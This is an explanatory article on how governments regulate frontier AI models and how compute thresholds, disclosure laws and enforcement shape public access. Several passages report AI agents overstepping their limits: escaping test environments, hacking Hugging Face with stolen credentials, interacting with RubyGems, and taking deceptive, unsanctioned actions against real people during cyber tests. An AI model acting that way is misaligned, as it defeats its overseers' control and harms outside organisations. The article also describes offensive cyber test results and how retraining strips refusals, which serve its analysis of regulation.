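# Government safety regulation of advanced AI and its effects on public access

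## What access to advanced AI means and why governments restrict it

Government safety regulation of advanced AI consists of the laws, orders and agreements that states use to try to reduce the harm the most capable AI models could do. It mainly covers frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest level of capability at a given time. These models write, program, answer scientific questions and operate computers, often for hours without supervision. Almost any such regulation also changes who can use a model, when, at what price and with whose permission.

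For some years companies settled those matters themselves. In 2019 OpenAI, the American company that later made ChatGPT, released its language model GPT-2 in stages so that outsiders could study each version before the next came out. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from a London defence think tank, traces the practice from then to June 2026. That month, a US executive order provided for the government to preview the strongest models before any other user, on a voluntary basis, and a separate order led the developer Anthropic to suspend two models for all its customers.

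### How developers make and serve a model

A model of this kind is a network of simple computing units. What it has learned is stored in its weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections between units. In pre-training, developers show the network billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, and each time its output is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, people rate the model's answers, or a program checks its mathematics and code, and the algorithm adjusts the weights further to favour the answers that scored well. Developers also use this stage to teach the model to refuse dangerous requests. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, puts the cost of developing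 a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

Copying a trained model costs almost nothing. Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, has 405 billion weights. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) estimates that they take up at least 810 gigabytes of memory at their original precision, and many household hard drives hold more than that. Much AI regulation depends on the fact that a model costs far more to make than to copy. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model without the developer's help or consent.

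Most people use advanced AI through hosted access, in which the provider loads the model's weights onto its own servers and users send requests and receive answers over the internet. The provider can add a chat window, a web search tool and classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those they classify as dangerous. Safeguards are technical measures that stop a model from helping with harmful tasks, and the most common are classifiers and trained refusals.

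### The forms of access

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) proposed a six-level scale, from fully closed to fully open. For regulation, it helps to distinguish five forms of access by how much control the provider keeps over the user.

| Form of access | What the user can do | What the provider can monitor | What the provider can revoke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use inside the developer | Run, test and retrain the model, with or without safeguards | Whatever its own staff do, if it keeps records | Any use, at once |
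| Trusted access | Use a model early or with fewer restrictions, after vetting | Requests and answers, within the terms agreed | The user's place in the programme |
| Paid hosted access | Ask questions, build software on the model through a programming interface (API), sometimes fine-tune it | Requests and answers, within the terms agreed | The account, a feature or the whole model |
| Free hosted access | Ask questions through an app, up to a usage limit | Requests and answers | The account, the free allowance or the whole model |
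| Downloadable weights | Run, study, retrain and share the model, offline if need be | Nothing on the user's own machines | Nothing that users have already downloaded |

Outsiders know least about what happens inside AI developers. Before OpenAI released its Astra model, it disclosed that early tests could not rule out that the model had reached the "Critical" level of cyber ability in the company's safety policy. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. The public knew about the test results because OpenAI chose to publish them. Bengio and colleagues list models used only inside companies among the things policymakers know least about.

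Under trusted access, two customers of one company may be using rather different products with the same name. According to the Ukrainian news report *GPT-6.2 Astra від OpenAI розв'язала найскладнішу кіберзадачу за п'ять годин і $50*, published by UNIAN, OpenAI has said that the public version of GPT-6.2 Astra has stricter limits than the version given to government testers and that its cybersecurity functions require separate verification. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gives selected defenders a strong model for finding flaws in their own systems. RUSI reports complaints from security researchers in such programmes that they do not understand what kind of access they received.

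Ordinary hosted access is open to any customer who accepts the standard terms, and it lets the provider correct a fault for everybody at once. But the provider knows less about its customers than the table suggests. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has found attackers reaching hosted models through illegal resellers, according to *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro*, a report in the Brazilian newspaper O Liberal. In such cases the provider may see the requests without knowing who is sending them. Customers can also copy part of a model's ability by training a second model on its answers, which is known as distillation. Bengio and colleagues note that some researchers have done this with as few as 1,000 examples.

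Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and run it without relying on the provider. A hospital can keep patient data on its own machines, a small team can adapt the model to a minority language, and nobody can withdraw the version they use. But users can also remove the model's refusals with a little retraining. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out that well-meaning users sometimes do this by accident. They doubt that licence terms restrain determined users, since Chinese military researchers allegedly used Meta's models even though the licence prohibited military use. They also distinguish "open-weight" from "open source", because most developers who publish weights withhold the training data and much of the code.

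Solaiman and colleagues distinguish availability from access, since people may be unable to run a model they can download. By their early-2025 figures, running Llama 3.1 405B at reduced precision required at least eight Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $200,000 in total, excluding servers and electricity. Renting machines by the hour avoids the upfront cost, and smaller models run on a personal computer, with some loss of ability. Most popular models were free to use in limited amounts on servers run by others, so many people could use a "closed" model more easily than one they had to run themselves.

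### Where a government can step in

Governments can act at four points. During training, they can restrict the supply of chips or impose requirements on any model trained with more than a set amount of computation, known as a compute threshold. At release, they can require tests or a licence. While a model is in use, they can require the provider to vet customers, maintain filters and report incidents. They can also control transfer abroad, which covers shipping the weights and, as in the June 2026 order, letting foreigners use a model that stays on American servers.

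All four points remain open for as long as a hosted model runs, but publishing the weights closes most of them. Officials can still press sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face to take copies down, and they can prosecute people who do harm. Takedowns hinder casual users, but a motivated person will find another copy. Theft would have the same result as publication, without anyone having decided to release the weights. No theft of model weights had been publicly confirmed as of December 2025, though research that Bengio and colleagues cite suggests that AI data centres may not withstand the best-resourced attackers.

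### The risks that prompt action

Bengio and colleagues sort the dangers into malicious use, malfunction and systemic effects, which are the consequences of very wide use, such as lost jobs or weaker judgement in people who rely on AI. The evidence for these dangers is uneven. Studies up to the end of 2025 found no overall effect on employment, but some signs of falling demand for early-career workers in occupations exposed to AI, such as writing. Several developers added safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that a new model would help novices develop biological weapons. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) cites a statement from an April 2026 international meeting of experts in London, which warned that AI's growing capability at tasks such as pathogen design is lowering the expertise an attacker needs.

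Everyday malfunctions include invented facts, flawed code and misleading advice. Bengio and colleagues note that AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, are riskier because people have less chance to step in before a failure does harm. In August 2026 the NCSC responded to incidents in which frontier models had taken unsanctioned and sometimes deceptive actions on the open internet. In one incident, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests frontier models, found that AI agents had taken sustained action against real people and organisations during one of its own routine cyber tests.

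Officials can measure the danger of cyberattack more directly than any other, and AISI's results from 2026 partly explain their alarm. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, AISI reported. The institute then spent five months building a harder network, Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that both models had broken it.

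Zero Energy simulates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. It has separate corporate, management and research sections, a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and software that automatically blocks suspicious activity. Its builders did not deliberately leave a way in. Each model started on an attacker's computer with network access but no login credentials, and was told only to recover the scrambled form of the research section's main administrator password. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 completed runs. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports a median cost of $168 and a median time of 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra,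 compared with $429 and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra.

The conditions helped the attacker. AISI had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, and no human or AI defender was watching the network. One Windows feature that protects credentials was off because it worked badly in the simulation, and the systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. A mistake in the router's setup also let the models reach internal services without first breaking in from outside. However, the models had no internet connection, and AISI expects that they would do better with a bigger budget or a human guide.

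Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes Peter Haigh of the NCSC as saying the test does not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team. Help Net Security reports that he still thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks unaided.

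The disabled safeguards are the most important of these conditions for questions of access. The public uses both models with safeguards in place, so the test shows roughly what those safeguards prevent. A person with the weights could remove the safeguards. Haigh expects open-weight models of comparable cyber ability during 2027. He relies on AISI's finding that open releases trail the frontier by a few months. AISI's published comparison put the gap at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 through most of 2025. Haigh's forecast may be too early, because AISI cautioned that the measured gap does not predict whether open models will reproduce the larger jumps of 2026.

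### The dispute over restriction

The case for restriction starts from the fact that a developer that publishes dangerous model weights can never retrieve them, whereas a government that holds a model back too long can still allow its release later, with the loss of some months of benefit. Özcan and colleagues add that the lack of a catastrophe so far is poor evidence of safety, because capabilities keep rising and the first clear sign of danger may come after the release that caused it. Some propose judging each release by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds beyond what existing models and tools already make possible. But Bengio and colleagues warn that a series of releases that each add a little risk can together add a lot.

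Opponents argue that delay does harm, because defenders need strong models to find flaws in their own systems before attackers do, and poorer countries and small laboratories depend on open weights for much of what they can build. Restriction also leaves the technology with officials and the few firms able to build it. The machine-learning researcher Jeremy Howard argued in 2023 that such concentration could be more dangerous than wide access. RUSI raises more practical objections. The threshold for the American preview is classified, so outsiders cannot examine the criteria. Allied countries can lose access to a model overnight. A company that the government names as a trusted partner gains a commercial advantage, and a company that must bargain alone has little leverage to refuse. Countries that feel shut out may also turn to open-weight models, many of them Chinese, over which Washington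 has far less control.

Both sides have a point, and which is right in a given case probably depends on what happens during the delay. A six-month restriction could be very valuable if defenders use the model in that time to repair widely used software. But if the few organizations with access make little use of it, and open models then catch up, the public will have gone without the model and received little protection in return.

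### Using, studying and benefiting

"Access" can mean using a model, studying and changing it, or sharing in its benefits, and a rule may help one of these while harming another. A free chatbot lets hundreds of millions of people use a model that none of them can inspect. Independent evaluators need much deeper access than customers do, and RUSI observes that the European Union's code of practice for AI developers calls for "appropriate" access without defining it. Open weights are far better for study, but nobody can rebuild the model from scratch without the training data and code.

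Who benefits from AI depends on more than who is allowed to use it. At the end of 2025, at least 700 million people used leading AI systems every week. Bengio and colleagues estimate that this included more than half the population in some countries, but probably less than 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. The restrictions of 2026 cannot have caused this gap, because it existed before them. One cause is that models perform worse in languages with little presence online, which lifting a release restriction would not change. People can also benefit from a model they are not allowed to use. If a bank's security staff have trusted access and find a flaw before a thief does, all the bank's customers are safer, including those who have never used a chatbot.

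## Deciding which models a rule covers

Before a government can restrict AI models, it has to define which ones it means. Nobody can measure danger directly, so legislators choose a stand-in that is easier to check, such as the amount of computation used to build a model or the income of the company that made it. The term "frontier model" is too vague for a statute on its own. *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026) describes it as a label whose meaning shifts and which European law and American state laws tie to an amount of computation.

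California's law on frontier models, SB 53, includes useful criteria for judging any definition of which models a law covers. The statute, archived by AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires the state's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year, with the first review due by 1 January 2027. The department must consider whether developers can know before training that the law will apply, how simple this is to determine, and whether anyone besides the developer can verify the answer.

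### Training computation and model size

A floating-point operation (FLOP) is one addition or multiplication, and a compute threshold counts how many of them go into training a model. FLOPS, with a capital S, usually means operations per second, which is the speed of a chip or data centre. For a language model, a short formula gives a good estimate of the total:

C = 6ND

C is the training computation in FLOP. N is the number of parameters (in practice, the weights) that the model uses for each token, which is a word or part of a word. D is the number of tokens in the training data. The 6 is the approximate number of operations that training requires per token for each active weight. Processing the token takes one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the weight takes about four more operations.

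Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is a dense model, meaning it uses all its weights for every token. It has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, so its estimated training compute is 6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³), or about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is almost four times the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ and well below the American states' threshold of 10²⁶.

A hypothetical sparse model might have 2 trillion parameters but use only 50 billion of them to process each token. Training it on 30 trillion tokens would take 6 × (5 × 10¹⁰) × (3 × 10¹³), or 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below both thresholds. It would have about five times as many parameters as the dense model and be trained on nearly twice as much data, yet require less than a quarter of the computation.

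It is also close enough to the European threshold that it matters which computation counts. If the developer spent a little over 10²⁴ FLOP on further training, the total would pass 10²⁵. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) quotes the EU's AI Act as counting "cumulative" training computation, including fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data. California and New York also count fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. President Biden's 2023 executive order, since rescinded, set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ but left unclear whether fine-tuning counted.

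A rule based on parameter count would rank the two example models in the opposite order. Anyone with the weights can count the parameters, and the number indicates how much memory a user will need, but it does not measure how much training the model received. Parameter count has only a minor role in EU law. PPC Land, a trade news site, reports that the AI Act treats models with at least one billion parameters as showing significant generality, which helps determine whether they are "general-purpose".

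The main lines as of December 2026 are these:

| Law | Training computation | Company test | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Above 10²⁵ FLOP, the law presumes "systemic risk" | None | Enforceable since August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Above 10²⁶ | More duties above $500 million annual revenue | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | Above 10²⁶ | More duties above $500 million annual revenue | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
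| Illinois SB 315 | Above 10²⁶ | More duties for "large frontier developers" | Signed 6 July 2026 |

The EU postponed parts of its AI Act in 2026, but the National Law Review reports that the rules for general-purpose models stayed on schedule. The New York entries follow the amended text in the New York State Senate's *An act to amend the general business law* (2026). Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* describes the Illinois law.

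Computation does well on California's first two criteria. Developers have to plan large training runs, so they can estimate the total computation before they start. EU law relies on this by requiring a provider to notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the threshold or of the provider expecting it to. Guidelines from the European Commission (2025) describe how to estimate the total from either the hardware or the model's architecture. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) adds that only a few companies can afford frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year, so a high threshold would exempt everyone else.

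### How compute lines fail

The computation used to train leading models has doubled about every six months, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), so a fixed computation threshold covers more models every year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median projection of 165 models above 10²⁵ FLOP and 81 above 10²⁶ FLOP by the end of 2028. Mondaq cites analysts who expect about 30 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

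Better algorithms produce the opposite error, because developers need less and less computation to reach a given ability. If the computation needed halved every year, an ability that first took 10²⁶ FLOP would take less than 10²⁵ after three and a half years. A fixed threshold can therefore cover a growing number of models that are no longer exceptional, while missing new models that use less computation but have the abilities that worried legislators when they set the threshold.

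France and Germany have pushed to raise the EU's threshold for "systemic" AI models to ease the burden on local firms, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). The Commission can itself change the threshold through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. It had not committed to doing so by April 2026, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test for EU's AI* (Bertuzzi, 2026). A higher threshold would exempt models that are now ordinary, but it would also exempt more cheap and capable ones.

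Developers can also stay below a threshold on purpose. *Beyond Training* (2026), drawing on work by Pistillo and Villalobos, lists four techniques: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding an already trained model, and using extra computation when the model runs. Legislators have found the last especially hard to address. A model that works on a problem for longer often gives better answers, but none of the regimes that *Beyond Training* compares imposes obligations based on this extra computation.

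Distillation causes a similar problem, because a distilled model needs far less training than the larger model it copies. According to JD Supra, New York's original law covered distilled models if the computation cost more than $5 million. The amended law dropped that clause. The European rule on synthetic data probably counts some of the computation used to generate the larger model's examples, but this may be a tiny fraction of the computation used to train the larger model.

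*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that existing regimes rely on the figures developers report and that none has an independent technical means of verifying them. The formula is easy to use, but outsiders need N and D, which many developers keep secret. Inspectors might not be free to share these figures either. The Advanced AI Framework, a policy proposal from Anthropic (2026), would have independent evaluators examine models but bar them from disclosing confidential details such as a model's architecture, cost or size.

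*The Closing Window* (2026) says strict controls on training require two conditions, that dangerous models need large clusters of chips the government can monitor and that any model below the threshold is harmless. Distributed training could break the first condition by spreading one large run across many small clusters. A government could respond by limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, lowering their permitted size, or having internet providers look for suspicious traffic. Each measure would put more ordinary users of computing under surveillance.

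Compute thresholds can still be useful. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the state's governor commissioned, concludes that they may work best as an easy first filter to find developers who deserve closer scrutiny. That seems right for disclosure duties, where a wrong classification leads to some extra paperwork, but a compute threshold is a much weaker basis for stopping a release.

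### Revenue, spending and rules for whole companies

In California and New York, anyone who trains a model above 10²⁶ FLOP is a "frontier developer" with modest duties. A developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year is a "large frontier developer" and must also publish a safety framework and risk assessments. California legislators raised the figure from $100 million in response to opposition, according to a State Assembly analysis. New York at first used a spending test of $100 million in total computation costs for frontier models. It adopted California's revenue figure in an amended act that Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 27 March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

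Revenue is fairly easy to verify, but it measures commercial success. A well-funded laboratory with no product could train the strongest model and remain in the lighter tier, while a new AI laboratory inside a large retail group would start in the heavier one. Anthropic's proposal addresses the first case by also counting spending. It would cover developers that train models using more than 10²⁵ FLOP and have either annual AI revenue above $500 million or an annual AI research and development budget above $1 billion. The company has since shared a draft bill based on this framework with members of Congress, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

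David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected on 30 November to a 10²⁵ FLOP cutoff. He argued that it is about 100 times below the roughly 10²⁷ FLOP of leading models, and so would burden smaller developers while established companies could absorb the cost (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026). He is right about the gap, but a 10²⁵ cutoff combined with Anthropic's second condition would exempt nearly every start-up, because few earn or spend enough to meet it. His objection is stronger in Europe, where the threshold applies regardless of company size.

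A government could also regulate the company as a whole, including its security, research practices and internal use of models. California already requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally. *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (Random Lengths News, 2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations in November 2026 for a power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its successor without human input. Limiting the computation used to train one model would be a poor way to control this, because the concern is what a company does with its models. However, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* considers generic developer-level thresholds undesirable in the current market. A company's size is a poor guide to what any one of its models can do.

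### Capability and rank

Measured capability is closest to what regulators care about. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already use capability thresholds in their safety policies to decide when to strengthen security or restrict a release. In law, a capability threshold could cover a distilled model that falls below a compute threshold, and it could exclude a model above the compute threshold that is good only at harmless tasks.

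But the developer learns the result only after it has trained the model, and the tests soon become outdated, as AISI found with Zero Energy. Once most new models pass a test, a rule based on it covers nearly all of them and no longer separates out the most dangerous ones. Results also depend on how much time, money and expert help the testers give the model, so two honest laboratories can disagree about whether the rule covers it. And a test can detect only the dangers its designers thought of. For that reason, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) rejects evaluations as the main trigger for a pause, though it would use them to adjust the compute threshold over time.

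A threshold based on rank would cover whichever models are strongest at the time. The AI Act partly takes this approach, since the Commission can consider whether a model's capabilities match or exceed those of "the most advanced models". Technology's Legal Edge, a legal blog, notes that the standard is deliberately broad. Using rank keeps the number of regulated models manageable without constant amendments. However, a developer cannot know before training how good its rivals' models will be, and a model that could help someone build a weapon remains just as dangerous after a better one is released.

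### Published and secret thresholds

Developers face the most uncertainty when the government keeps the threshold secret. Under the US order of June 2026, the government uses classified benchmarks to determine which models it asks to preview, and Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* reports that the director of the National Security Agency makes the final decision. A developer may not know that its model qualifies until officials say so, and by then it may have promised customers a release date.

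De Mooy (2026) argues in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI Framework* that secrecy on this scale is unnecessary. She points out that for decades the US government published limits in its export rules, such as the length of an encryption key or the performance of computing hardware, while keeping its assessment methods classified. Companies could work out their obligations from their own designs. In the 1990s, for example, American firms could export software with 40-bit encryption keys fairly freely, so Netscape gave foreign users of its browser weaker encryption than it gave Americans.

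Public limits also encourage companies to design around them. After the US restricted exports of advanced AI chips in October 2022, Nvidia made versions for China that fell just within the limits, and a year later officials tightened the rules. A further difficulty with AI models is that nobody chooses a model's hacking ability as directly as an engineer chooses the length of an encryption key. A developer that knew the exact tests could even train its model to do badly on them.

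De Mooy proposes keeping the test material classified but publishing the categories of capability that trigger review, the standard of evidence, and a computing or capability screen that officials can update. Publishing these would reveal little that an attacker could use. Not every developer could predict the result, but a company training a small translation model would know that its model did not need review.

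### Who falls outside the line

These laws do not cover most people and businesses that use AI. New York does not treat companies as frontier developers if they only use, host or build applications on other developers' models, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The state also exempts academic research at its accredited universities.

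In Europe, someone who modifies an open-weight model generally becomes its legal provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original, according to the law firm Freshfields. For the dense model above, that is about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A hospital that fine-tuned all of that model's weights on a billion tokens of medical text would use about 2.4 × 10²¹ FLOP, roughly 5,000 times less. So ordinary adaptation does not make someone a provider under this rule, even when a small amount of retraining is enough to remove a model's refusals.

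A model below the line may be cheaper for users or reach them sooner, because its developer has fewer duties, but it may also come without a published risk assessment. The sparse model in the example would reach the public on those terms however capable it was. A capability line would bring it under the rule, which could delay or restrict the kind of cheap model that small laboratories and poorer countries depend on. Under a revenue line, its treatment would depend on who released it. Under a rank-based line, restrictions on a model would lapse as newer models overtook it, so access would widen at the pace of competition, whether or not defenders had caught up.

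*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that these thresholds all specify what developers must do as capability rises, but do little to specify which users may have that capability. One company above a threshold can therefore sell its model to anyone who pays, while another above the same threshold limits access to customers it has vetted.

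## Disclosure, audit and incident-reporting rules

California, New York and the EU require a company whose model crosses one of these thresholds to write down how it manages the gravest risks and to tell officials when something goes wrong. The company usually doesn't need anyone's permission to release the model. Six companies have made similar promises to the White House, but those promises are not legally binding.

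| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Binding since 1 January 2026 | Binding from 1 January 2027 | The Act is binding; the Code is a voluntary way to comply | Voluntary |
| Enforcer | State attorney general | State attorney general, with a new office in the Department of Financial Services | The European Commission's AI Office | None |
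| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | None |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | None |

### From framework to release day

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a company-wide "frontier AI framework" and comply with it. According to Mondaq's *California Enacts SB-53*, the framework must describe the developer's thresholds for judging a model capable of catastrophe, its safeguards, its security for unreleased weights and its handling of models that only its own staff use. A catastrophe means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A developer that materially changes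 its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

New York's law closely follows California's, but it requires the company to describe its measures "in detail", while California requires only a description of its "approach". Both states let the company set its own limits on risk and can fine it for ignoring them.

The safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice is more specific about how a company decides whether to release a model. Signatories examine at least four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattack; and harmful manipulation. For each, they write scenarios of how the harm could happen, test the model, and estimate likelihood and severity. They then compare the result with limits they set beforehand, which makes it harder to relax a limit as a launch date approaches. They commit to releasing the model only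 if every risk is acceptable by their own criteria. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed the Code and Meta has not. Meta must still comply with the Act and show in some other way that it does.

California also requires the company to publish a transparency report before or when it releases the model. The report must give the intended uses and any restrictions, and a large developer must add its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results. No official approves the report, and there is no waiting period. In Europe the company sends the AI Office a longer report, in which it argues that the model's risks are acceptable. It publishes a summary only if the model may be riskier than comparable ones already on the European market. Europe's rules therefore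 probably give officials more information than California's do, but give the public less.

### Incidents and whistleblowers

Once the model is in use, the company must report any "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services. According to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), the term covers theft of weights or loss of control that leads to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model that deceives its developer to get around safety controls. Earlier drafts were broader, but legislators narrowed some categories to incidents that cause harm, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. As a result, the state may never learn of some near misses.

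In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a supposedly isolated test environment and used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI called the incident unprecedented, but no reports mention deaths or injuries, so the clause on deception would be the most likely of these definitions to apply. New York's version covers only deception outside an evaluation, and this attack began during one.

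The public might not see the reports that companies file. The text of SB 53 published by the law firm Sidley exempts incident reports, whistleblowers' reports and assessments of internal use from public records requests. New York's new office will publish annual reports on AI safety starting in 2028.

Employees are another source of information. SB 53 forbids developers to retaliate against covered staff who disclose catastrophic risks, and it requires large developers to run an anonymous reporting channel. Employees can sue over retaliation, but only the attorney general can sue over a missing or false report. The EU's AI Office has opened a confidential whistleblower tool and can interview company staff during investigations, according to the Associated Press's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026).

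### Auditors and the White House Accord

SB 53 makes the company describe how it uses outside assessors but does not make it hire any. The European Code requires independent evaluators unless the company shows that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, or it cannot find a qualified evaluator.

The broadest US promise of outside audits is in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for artificial intelligence of any kind. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. Each company monitors its models for dangerous capabilities and hacking. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor checks it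 again, and an independent board committee receives all their reports.

The White House announced the Accord's first deadlines on 3 December, after meeting the companies. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a plan for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards in place. The board committee's deadline is softer, since companies "will aim" to have it meet by the same day, according to the White House wording quoted by CNA (2026). Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore meet every deadline and release several models before any audit is complete.

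Trump called the Accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. The Accord creates no new regulatory requirements, though it says legislators might eventually turn its measures into law.

### What officials have enforced

California's most prominent action against a frontier developer relies on older laws. On 16 November 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) and other news reports describe claims of public nuisance and unfair competition, and do not mention SB 53. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the ones he considers risky, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He also seeks $2,500 per violation, secure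 test environments and better monitoring, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory has identified.

The EU's AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. One set of requests covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that another set went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

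OpenAI and Anthropic received requests after their agents hacked outside organisations during tests. Citing Euronews, Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that both had already voluntarily handed over documents, which the AI Office found insufficient. Soares (2026) writes in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that OpenAI had also failed to file a required report on an incident in May, when its models left their test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a software platform.

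### The EU's power to pull a model

If the answers to a request are inadequate, the AI Office can run its own tests on the model and then order corrective measures. In serious cases it can require the company to restrict the model in the EU, withdraw it from sale or recall it. For a hosted model, withdrawal and recall have much the same effect, because the provider can switch off European accounts. A recall would do little about weights that people have already downloaded.

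Reports up to early December 2026 mention no use of this power. Lawmakers and the Commission also disagree about its scope, because the AI Act regulates products on the market and the recent attacks came from models under test. Four members of the European Parliament, including its lead negotiator on the Act, say the rules do not cover research and testing. A Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told AFP that the law applies from the testing phase if a loss of control affects the EU's internal market. Even if he is right, withdrawal is a poor remedy for an accident in testing. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a provider can say it has shut down the model and switched to another. He suggests regulators could require restrictions on internet access until the company has fixed the problem.

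The Commission may also be reluctant to act for political reasons. An AFP report in The New Indian Express, *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, quotes an unnamed EU official who admitted that the bloc might hesitate to use its full powers against American firms because Europe depends on their technology. The report also puts the AI Office's staff at around 125.

### Federal attempts to override state law

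As of early December 2026, no federal statute overrides SB 53 or the RAISE Act. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) recounts that the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025, Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to form a team to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also makes states whose AI rules are judged "onerous" ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a statement that federal rules implicitly override conflicting state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that the privacy group EPIC believes neither the president nor the commission has the power to override state laws.

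Political pressure has had more effect than these legal theories. In February the White House wrote to a Utah legislator that a state bill requiring safety plans and incident reports was "unfixable". Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill cleared a House committee without dissent and then died in the Senate. In May, Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with a lighter one before any court ruled on suits from xAI and the Justice Department.

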